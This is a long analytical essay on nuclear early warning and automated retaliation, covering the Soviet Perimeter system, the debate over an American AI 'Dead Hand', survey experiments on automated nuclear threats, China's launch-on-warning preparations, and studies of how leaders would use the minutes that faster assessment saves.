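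People had the clearest permission to disagree with the machine when doing so was part of their job. Petrov could call the alarm false without defying an order, because his centre existed to judge whether alarms were real. The officer on the *Vincennes* who mentioned a commercial aircraft was free to speak, but his remark did not trigger any procedure. After June 1980, SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data before they alerted the bombers, whether or not anyone was suspicious.

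People's expectations may have mattered as much as any of these conditions. Petrov expected a massive attack, so he doubted a warning of only five missiles. The *Vincennes* crew expected an attack by Iranian aircraft, so it mistook an airliner for a fighter. In a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions, a false report of a ship carrying nuclear components was easy to believe. Four cases chosen for their outcomes cannot show which condition matters most, but they suggest that people are least likely to catch a machine's error when it matches what they already fear, as a false report of a large attack would in a nuclear crisis.

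## Perimeter and the automation of retaliation

In the 1970s Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, a system that could order nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Early warning systems report missiles in flight, but Perimeter acts only after it detects nuclear explosions on the country's own territory, so a false report of missiles, such as the one Petrov rejected in 1983, could not set it off alone.

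Perimeter arguably makes a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on warning. Its safety depends partly on whether a person or a machine gives the final order, which is still disputed.

### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send what Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, calls a preliminary command. This opened the channels that carry a launch order. It also allowed at least one reserve command post to issue the order itself under certain conditions. Podvig's account and that of Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, together give the following rule:

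1. Check whether the leaders have sent the preliminary command. Without it, the reserve post cannot order a launch.
2. Check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If there are none, keep waiting.
3. Check for contact with the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. If contact exists, leave the decision to them.
4. If contact is lost, pass the authority to launch to the duty crew in a protected bunker.
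5. If the crew orders retaliation, launch command rockets that broadcast the order to the surviving missiles.

Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect explosions, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Requiring several kinds of evidence would exclude many false triggers, such as earthquakes, which shake the ground but produce no burst of radiation. The number of sensors that had to agree is not publicly known.

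A command rocket carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. An attack might destroy cables and radio stations on the ground, but a transmitter high above the country could still reach the missile fields. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a buried antenna near Moscow that would send the launch order to command rocket sites up to 600 miles away. The rockets would record the order and take off. During a flight of about 30 minutes, they would transmit it, with the unlock codes, to modern land-based missiles, which could launch without action by their local crews.

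On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart, but did not at first recognise the launches as a test of this chain. Blair later learned that the General Staff had sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which took off towards the Kamchatka peninsula. The test is good evidence that the transmission worked, but it provides little evidence about who would make the decision in a war, because the General Staff was running the exercise.

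### A crew's decision or a machine's

Blair thought people had almost no part in the decision once the General Staff had activated the system. In his account, electronic devices detected the explosions and the loss of contact, then composed the launch order. A small team had to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures". He based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details.

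Much of the evidence for a less automatic system comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, which went on combat duty in 1985. A profile in West Hawaii Today (2012) credits him with perfecting the system and describes it as "partially automatic". Podvig relies on Yarynich's 2003 book about nuclear command for the conditions that the reserve post had to check. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote in *The Dead Hand* that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders gave the order. That phrase is consistent with either a crew or a computer issuing the launch order, because the order would travel to the missiles at the same speed in both cases.

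Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the automatic launch of missiles with an automatic decision to retaliate. In a discussion below the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig accepted that missiles could launch without their local crews but denied that Perimeter had ever had an "automatic response". He thought Blair had confused the two. The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, which The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes as very similar to Perimeter's. Such rockets therefore do not prove that a computer decides when to retaliate.

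The best evidence against a fully automatic Perimeter is a Soviet document from 1985. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that officials had neglected a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, leaders would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Perimeter had already passed its test by then, so he would have had little reason to complain if it had been the system he wanted. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among leaders and that Soviet forces never operated in a fully automated mode.

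The fully automatic design would have removed the crew's decision from step 4 and left the other conditions in place. It is uncertain how much that decision mattered, because, as Podvig acknowledges, nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had. A crew in a bunker, with instruments showing explosions and no answer from Moscow, would have little information that the sensors lacked. If its orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, it would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews of 2003, formally in control but with few grounds for refusing.

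### Perimeter since the Cold War

Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending lavishly to modernise Perimeter and keep it on alert. Lowther and McGiffin reported in 2019 on a later interview in which Colonel General Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, said the system was working and had been improved. No independent public evidence shows its present condition or whether Russia has changed the crew's role.

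Russian politicians have begun to mention Perimeter in public quarrels. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to the Dead Hand in a social media post aimed at Donald Trump. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark was a taunt and gave no information about how the system works.

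### Whether assured retaliation gives leaders time

Yarynich shared Blair's worry that an attack could destroy the command network before anyone ordered retaliation. After his work on Perimeter, he used computer models at a General Staff research centre and concluded that command systems were the most vulnerable part of the nuclear forces. Leaders have less reason to launch before the warheads land if a reserve post can order retaliation after they are killed.

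Assured retaliation also raises the confidence a leader should have before launching, because it reduces the harm of holding back during a real attack. The threshold would be 50 per cent if that harm equalled the harm of a mistaken launch, and about 91 per cent if it were a tenth as large. In the earlier example of a crisis, an alarm from a system with one false alarm in 50 years was 83 per cent likely to be real, so with these thresholds a leader would launch without Perimeter but wait with it.

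The preliminary command could also relieve some of the pressure on leaders, because it lets them respond to an ambiguous warning by preparing to retaliate without ordering a launch. If no warheads land, no retaliation follows. The Russian leaders' briefcases, including the one Yeltsin said he had used in 1995, are terminals for sending this command.

Soviet planning before Perimeter partly supports the argument. According to Podvig, a high-level commission recommended in the late 1960s riding out an attack and then retaliating. Planners considered launch on warning but rejected it as the main option. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late. The planners also needed only a small part of the force to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive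 and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Perimeter can deliver a launch order only to missiles that survive an attack. A leader who expected to lose nearly all the missiles would still have a reason to launch early, however reliable the command rockets were.

Secrecy weakens the deterrent effect of such a system. An American planner who did not know about Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine fails to prevent a war because the Soviet leaders have not yet announced it. Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary would have avoided that mistake. According to Podvig, however, Soviet leaders did not try to explain to the United States how their system worked.

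But Perimeter could reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm even while it was secret, because Soviet leaders only had to believe in it themselves to feel safe enough to wait. Lowther and McGiffin claim that once the United States learned of the system, it signalled in its doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If so, disclosure also reduced the fear that had led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

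Perimeter could still respond to the wrong event. None of the false alarms described so far involved a nuclear explosion, so none would have met all its conditions. But an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb in Moscow could produce the radiation, the shock and the loss of contact at once. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 during a crisis of mistaking some event for a nuclear attack, and contact with the leaders is down 1 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the chance of both together is one in 100,000. If a tenth of the mistaken events also break contact, the chance of both rises to about one in 9,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why common-cause failures matter as much here as they do for satellites and radars.

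Leaders would also activate Perimeter when an error was most likely to be dangerous. Because the preliminary command launches nothing, they could send it on fairly weak evidence, and a series of alarms might keep the system active for long periods. In a war, conventional bombing could cut communications while a limited nuclear strike set off the sensors. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to respond to a single explosion, assuming it was an accident. A fully automatic system could do the same only if its designers had programmed it to.

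It is harder to know whether Russian leaders would use the time. In the early 1980s, as Perimeter neared service, the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate during an attack. Leaders would wait for the first explosions, but engineers strengthened the forces so that missiles could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Launching on warning alone remained technically possible.

Russia has since put that option in writing in its 2020 nuclear doctrine, which reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after reliable data showed ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons as grounds for nuclear use. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to make an attacker uncertain, and he thinks the underlying procedures still favour waiting. Others disagree. The Federation of American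 Scientists' undated page *Strategic Command and Control* describes launch on warning as the principle of the Soviet system and says that Russia still practises it regularly. Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian general, saw no reason to believe that either country had given up launch on warning.

Podvig's case rests on Soviet documents and participants' accounts, which are better evidence about the Soviet period than about Russia today. Perimeter lets Russian leaders wait, but nothing commits them to wait. A leader who doubted that the system would work, or who hoped to destroy enemy missiles still in their silos, could launch on warning.

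### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, suggested in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They argued that hypersonic missiles and hard-to-detect cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre. Lowther and McGiffin quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

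Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions and saw serious drawbacks in all of them. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving land-based missiles around by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place fast missiles near its adversaries, so that they too would be short of time and might agree to arms control.

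In the AI system, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. The computer would then detect an attack, choose the matching response and direct it. As Lowther and McGiffin themselves pointed out, the system would go well beyond a "dead man" switch, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. The comparison with Perimeter is misleading because Perimeter waits for explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the American system would automate launch on warning.

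A president who decided in advance could spend weeks on a choice that now allows only minutes, but would have to make it without knowing the circumstances of the alarm. When a radar mistook the moon for missiles in 1960, a program with fixed responses would have taken Khrushchev's whereabouts into account only if someone had included them in its rules. Even a low rate of false alarms would be dangerous without a person to reject them. If satellites and radars together raised one false alarm every 50 years, as in the earlier example with shared causes, a system that always responded would have an 18 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within ten years.

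The proposal quickly drew replies. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described it as giving AI control of the launch button and noted "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Some people who favour AI elsewhere in nuclear forces also oppose this use. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who support AI in early warning, wrote in 2021 that "We cannot outsource nuclear decision-making" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz).

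Lowther and McGiffin were right that some missiles leave no time for a decision, and Blair's timeline shows the same for a submarine missile that lands within ten minutes. The lack of time is a reason to automate the response only if the United States must retaliate before the warheads land. Lowther and McGiffin objected to riding out an attack because many Americans would die, but automatic retaliation would not prevent those deaths either. It could destroy weapons that the enemy had not yet fired, but not missiles already in flight. Their stronger argument is that certain retaliation would deter the attack. Forces and communications that survive a first strike can also make retaliation certain, without having a computer assess the warning.

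They were less committed to the idea than their article's title suggests. They acknowledged that AI has many failures and that a program cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars the way another program learned the board game Go. They also wrote that their main concern was the loss of decision time, whichever remedy the country chose. Five years later they returned to the subject in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They cited the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine, and described their earlier proposal as a partial answer to the problem.

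Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, suggested a different limit in an interview with ChinaTalk. He wanted a person to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but expected that AI might make some decisions once a nuclear war had begun. That standard would rule out the American proposal, because the computer could order a launch before any warhead had exploded. It would less clearly rule out an automatic version of Perimeter.

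### Automated launch as a threat

All these designs are meant to deter an attack on the country that owns them, but a government could also automate its weapons to make another country give way. Nuclear threats against a nuclear-armed state are often hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared these confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the launch decision to a computer would have a similar effect.

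They ran three survey experiments in Britain. The first, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of parliament (MPs). Everyone read a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

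Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO does so. In the ordinary form, people keep control of the weapons. In the automated form, Russia's AI systems would launch as soon as its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Members of the public saw one form, chosen at random, while MPs saw both in random order.

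The table gives the difference that automation made compared with the ordinary nuclear threat.

| Measure | Public, first survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to defying the threat | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

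On a simpler measure, MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat, a net change of ten or eleven people in a group of 117. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) called the effects "meaningful but modest". The article, published in August, also reports that credibility rose by over 13 points among the public. That figure probably comes from the second survey, since the article mentions a sample of more than 1,000.

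The second survey was a harder test because it left out the first survey's statement that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. The MPs, who also read the milder wording, became somewhat more willing to back down, although they did not think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have felt that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The result could also be due to chance, since the sample was small and there were several outcomes.

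Much of the effect came from making a nuclear threat explicit, whether or not it was automated. In the first survey, 35 per cent of respondents thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for defying Russia fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Among MPs, average opposition to defying the threat rose from 2.5 on the seven-point scale to 2.8 for the ordinary nuclear threat and 3.0 for the automated one.

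The threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Explicit nuclear threats made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions.

The imaginary Russian system would be far more dangerous than Perimeter. It would launch when sensors reported a conventional attack, before any nuclear explosion and while Putin was alive and able to decide. A false alarm that a Soviet officer could once dismiss would lead directly to a nuclear strike. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of such malfunctions, of hacking and of machine-learning programs whose decisions nobody can explain. They cite war games in which players could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched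 a nuclear attack. They conclude that NATO countries should not build automated launch systems, even if threatening to use them would sometimes work.

A government that wanted to make such a threat would first have to convince others that the system existed. The surveys avoided this difficulty because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In reality, a state would be unlikely to show its code to an enemy, who might find a weakness in it. It could also gain some of the benefit by bluffing. Khrushchev said in 1959 that "our rockets will fire automatically", although Soviet crews still stored nuclear warheads separately from their missiles.

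Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, opposes letting AI decide on a launch. But he argues, according to the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, that attackers will be more cautious if they merely suspect that retaliation could be automatic. If he is right, a state could get some of the deterrent effect without building an automatic system. But adversaries who suspected it had one might build their own.

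## Whether faster assessment gives leaders more time or less

Perimeter was one way to let leaders wait. Supporters of AI in missile warning argue that software could be another, because judging an alarm sooner would leave the leader more of the missile's flight time to decide. In the American timeline, instant detection and assessment would add at most four minutes to the decision time if everything else stayed the same. But military planners could use the saved minutes for something else, and rival states could change their forces in response.

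### The case for more time

A program can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more data. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the research institute Chatham House, that in early warning this could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Pranay Vaddi made a similar argument to ChinaTalk. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

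Military officials often call the benefit of faster assessment "decision advantage". The phrase can mean more time to think, but it often means deciding faster than an opponent. A command that pursued speed for its own sake might give none of the saved time to the president.

Better sensors could also reveal an enemy's preparations before a launch, for example by spotting mobile launchers leaving their bases. Like predictive software, this could give leaders hours or days to check a report, but it could also tempt them to strike first. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that AI could give decision makers more time, citing an essay on "left of launch" operations against missiles still on the ground.

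In some cases, automation may only prevent a loss of time. Falcone and colleagues point out that American crews must now watch two major nuclear rivals and compare growing amounts of radar and intelligence data. If the extra data would otherwise lengthen the assessment from three minutes to five, software that kept it at three would be valuable, even though the president would have no more time to decide than today.

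A faster assessment also has to be clear enough to use. Messmer warns that neural networks, a common type of machine-learning program, reach conclusions that are hard to explain, and that operators may lack the time or information to challenge them. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in internet governance, who expects this difficulty to make people doubt a system's decisions in an emergency. If the president asked why the program was reporting an attack and nobody could answer, the discussion might use up the minutes the program had saved.

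### Where the saved minutes could go

If software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, planners could give the president the two minutes saved to make a decision. The president would get no extra decision time if planners instead lengthened the briefing, or required the missiles to launch two minutes earlier in case the first warheads arrived ahead of schedule.

The United States has previously used extra warning time to support a faster response. In the 1960s its radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, and in the 1970s infrared satellites roughly doubled that. According to Falcone and colleagues, the country adopted launch under attack in 1979 because officials feared for the silos and command posts. The satellites made this choice more practical, though they did not force it. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option puts pressure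 on a president, because holding fire becomes a decision with its own political and military risks.

Other states may make the same choice. If AI helps a country find an enemy's mobile launchers and submarines, the enemy may fear that too few of its weapons would survive a first strike. Su and colleagues warn that a state with this fear might adopt launch on warning to preserve its deterrent. They also say that fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack could lead states to automate their warning systems further. The United States, the Soviet Union and now China have built warning satellites and the means to launch before an attack lands. The claim that AI would push another state to do the same is conjecture.

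A rival could also shorten its missiles' flight time, but there is no well-documented case of a state doing this because another had learned to assess warnings faster. States have moved weapons closer to each other for other reasons. In November 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, from where they could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded by announcing that the Soviet Union would place weapons in ocean areas closer to the United States. Vladimir Putin likewise presented Russia's Avangard hypersonic weapon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, not to faster warning.

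Singer thinks AI is also already reducing decision time through its use in boost-glide weapons such as Avangard, which ride a rocket to high speed and then glide and manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. These weapons are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI-enabled guidance helps them steer around sensors and get closer before anyone detects them. He estimates that this cuts a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10 minutes.

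The comparison exaggerates the change, because Blair's timeline leaves only seven to ten minutes even for an ordinary land-based missile. Infrared satellites can also detect the plume of the rocket that launches a glider. Gliders mainly reduce radar warning. A ground radar can detect an object at height *h* from about √(2*rh*) away, where *r* is the Earth's radius. It could detect a glider at 50 kilometres from about 800 kilometres away, a distance the glider would cover in under three minutes at five kilometres a second. It could detect a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from more than 3,000 kilometres away. Gliders could therefore leave the president with a satellite warning but no radar evidence until the last few minutes.

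An attacker could also interfere with the warning software. Falcone and colleagues describe "spoofing", or feeding false data into a system, which could hide incoming missiles and leave less time to respond. Hiding a launch for three minutes would cancel all the time gained by making the assessment instant.

### One minute gained and ten lost

The table applies the earlier formula for decision time to a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight. In the second column, assessment is one minute faster. In the third, a rival has also moved its missiles closer, which shortens their flight by ten minutes. In the last column, detection and assessment are instant.

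| | Today | Faster assessment | Faster assessment, shorter flight | Instant detection and assessment, shorter flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Assessment | −3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Convening and briefing | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Transmission and launch | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Decision time** | **10** | **11** | **1** | **4** |

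Even instant software cannot make up for the missiles' shorter flight time. The president might also have less information, because the order would have to go out ten minutes after the enemy's launch, and in Blair's timeline the radars do not detect the warheads until the tenth to fifteenth minute. Radars might detect missiles fired from nearby sooner, but the president would have little time to learn of the detection.

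This is an argument against faster assessment only if faster assessment causes the rival to move its missiles. If the rival would have moved them anyway, the president would have one minute with the software and none without it. If faster assessment raises the probability of the move by *q*, the average decision time changes by 1 − 10*q* minutes, which is negative if *q* is more than 10 percentage points. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *q*. The average also understates the harm, because cutting a president's time from ten minutes to one does more harm than raising it from ten to eleven does good.

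### China's early warning counterstrike

China's forces show how a state can come to face this deadline. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. For decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack had landed.

The Pentagon's latest report on China's military, dated 23 December 2025, describes preparations for a faster response. The China specialist Andrew Erickson summarises its main findings in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025) and in a later post. Erickson writes that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably detect the missiles while they are still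 thousands of kilometres away. According to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, the Pentagon thinks China probably added two warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025.

These times are close to the American ones, for which Blair allowed one minute for detection and three for assessment. The comparison is rough, because an alert may reach a Chinese command centre before anyone has judged whether it is a false alarm. The figures also describe satellites and radars, so they do not show that AI made the process fast.

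Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon thinks China has put missiles into more than 100 silos, and that these are "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike. "Early warning counterstrike" is the Pentagon's name for China's version of launch on warning. The Pentagon is less certain how far the work has progressed. A sentence quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military* says only that China "probably made progress on its attempts" in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade.

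When reporters asked about the silos, the Chinese foreign ministry did not confirm or deny the details. Its spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the United States of looking for a "pretext" to upgrade its own nuclear forces, The Edge Singapore reported. China still officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but a 2015 government white paper listed strategic early warning and rapid reaction among the nuclear capabilities China would improve.

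China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is compatible in principle with the new capability, because a country that launches after an enemy has fired is not the first to use them. But if China launched in response to a false alarm, it would be the first user without intending to be.

Under the old arrangement, a Chinese leader warned of an attack could put off any decision until warheads had landed, and could then wait as long as the surviving forces and communications lasted. If China launched on warning and its other steps took as long as the American ones, the leader would have about ten minutes to decide. Better warning would then have reduced the leader's time, although it might also have saved more missiles. Chinese leaders could still choose to wait, as Podvig thinks Soviet leaders probably would have done once they had a similar option.

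Chinese strategists have long worried that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could leave China unable to retaliate. China may have built the satellites because it already wanted to launch sooner, so it would be wrong to conclude that fast warning made it change its plans.

A third country prepared to launch on warning would also add its own false alarms. If the United States, Russia and China each had one convincing false alarm every 50 years, there would be one somewhere about every 17 years, compared with every 25 years for two countries. A new system may be less reliable at first, as the Soviet satellites were in 1983.

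### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are so close that faster assessment could hardly give either leader time to launch on warning. A missile on a simple ballistic path flies for about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds, where *R* is the distance in metres and *g* is gravitational acceleration, 9.8 m/s². Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, so the flight would take a little over six minutes. The formula ignores powered flight, air resistance and the curve of the Earth, but it is accurate enough for a comparison.

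In the American timeline, gathering and briefing the leader takes six minutes. Even if software detected and assessed the missile instantly, the briefing would end about when the warhead arrived. No order could reach the missile crews in time unless the leader had already delegated the decision to an officer or a machine.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from inside India until it crashed about seven minutes later, which gives a sense of how little time either country would have to assess a cruise missile attack. India acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The two countries were at peace at the time, and a single missile did not look much like a surprise attack.

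Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian BrahMos missile heading for the Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead. He was speaking as a politician about an enemy's recklessness, so his figure is not a measurement, but it is plausible for a missile that travels about a kilometre a second. No sensor could have settled the question, because a nuclear warhead does not change how such a missile looks on radar.

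India's declared policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, while Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first. Neither country is known to have infrared warning satellites, so both depend mainly on having weapons that would survive an attack. AI could endanger those weapons if it helped one country find the other's mobile launchers. A leader who expected to lose them might delegate launch authority or strike at signs that the other country was preparing to attack. Both responses are conjecture, but in South Asia they are more realistic dangers than a leader using a faster warning to launch within six minutes.

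### How two warning systems can drive each other

A country that fears an attack may send its submarines to sea, disperse its bombers and move its leaders to shelters. These steps make its forces harder to destroy, but a country planning to strike first would take them too. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the political scientist Paul Bracken argued that two alert systems could therefore push each other to higher levels of alert. One side's precautions would look like preparations for war in the other's intelligence. The second side would then take its own precautions, which the first would see as proof that its fears were justified. Bracken compared the danger to the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's preparations gave its rivals a reason to hurry.

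Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that the risk was greatest when both sides had prepared to launch on warning, because they would then have little time to correct a mistaken belief. He also described a NORAD rule under which Soviet precautions could count as strategic intelligence and turn a single sensor's false alarm into a high-confidence report, even if the Soviet Union had taken them only because American forces had gone on alert.

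Parts of this sequence have happened. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, both superpowers raised the readiness of their forces. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, but Soviet leaders chose not to respond with a comparable alert. During the Able Archer exercise in November 1983, Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence officer, noticed unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert level. The president's advisory board later concluded that officers had reduced the risk by doing nothing, and that they had acted on instinct. No alert has yet led to a nuclear launch, so a loop that runs out of control remains a conjecture.

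In a simple model, faster assessment makes such a loop more dangerous if each side answers the other's latest precaution with a larger one. Suppose each answer is *k* times as large as the precaution before it. The answers shrink and the alarm dies down if *k* is 0.8, but they grow if it is 1.2. With *k* at 1.2 and one answer every six hours, the fourth answer, at the end of the first day, would be about twice as large as the original precaution. If automated assessment allowed one every hour, the twenty-fourth answer, at the end of the same day, would be about 80 times as large. Real forces would reach full alert long before that, but faster assessment would get them there in hours instead of days.

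Speed therefore matters most when each side already overreacts. Software could also change *k*. Detecting every truck that leaves a missile base would give nervous officials more to react to, while identifying routine exercises would give them less. The effect would also depend on whether the program's assessment automatically triggered alert measures. Perroots could advise his superiors to wait because a person still had to decide whether American forces would respond.

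### What people do with the minutes

The argument for more time assumes that leaders would use extra minutes well. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg used a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit to study how people behave in this situation. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from September to December 2021. Their participants were Princeton students and people who worked on policy in Washington.

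*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article reprinted by CND Salisbury, describes a virtual reality simulation in which each participant played the American president. An alarm sounded, an officer led the president to a secure room, and a clock began a 15-minute countdown. A voice from Strategic Command warned that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if the president did not decide in time. Advisers recommended three attack plans, the mildest of which would cause an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties.

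In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reprint of a December 2021 Guardian article, Kütt said that most participants chose to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond". He was describing the results so far and gave no percentages. A later seminar summary from Princeton SGS describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether a president would respond as rationally as American nuclear policy expects. They have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

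The participants had more time than a president would have by most estimates, and most still chose to attack. But the scenario favored attacking. Participants were told that waiting would mean losing the entire land-based missile force, a claim that the simulations cited by Falcone and colleagues contradict, and all three recommended plans were attacks. Because they all had 15 minutes, their choices cannot show whether people would have chosen differently with five minutes or 25.

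The project also had a political aim. Global Zero, the anti-nuclear movement Blair co-founded, helped pay for it. Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that she and Kütt wanted to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy as well as study behaviour. The results may still be right, but other researchers should repeat the experiment with a less one-sided briefing.

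Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test how the options offered affect people's choices. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people held fire when the list included an explicit choice not to launch. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest casualties chose not to launch at all. They could also have refused every plan on the shorter list, but Weiner thinks this would not have occurred to them. The Arithmetic of Compassion essay *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* also reports that most people chose some form of retaliation when they had no explicit option to hold fire.

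The psychologist Paul Slovic, the former nuclear strike adviser Daniel Post and their colleagues found a similar effect in a different scenario, in which a nuclear attack on Iran would save American troops. Some people who rejected an attack when they had only two choices accepted one that would kill 100,000 civilians when the list also included an attack that would kill two million, which made the smaller one look moderate. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments that began in 2019 and used variations of this scenario. It concludes that choices about nuclear weapons depend heavily on the context and the person. These respondents were considering a first strike in a conventional war, with no missiles on the way, so their answers are weak evidence about retaliation.

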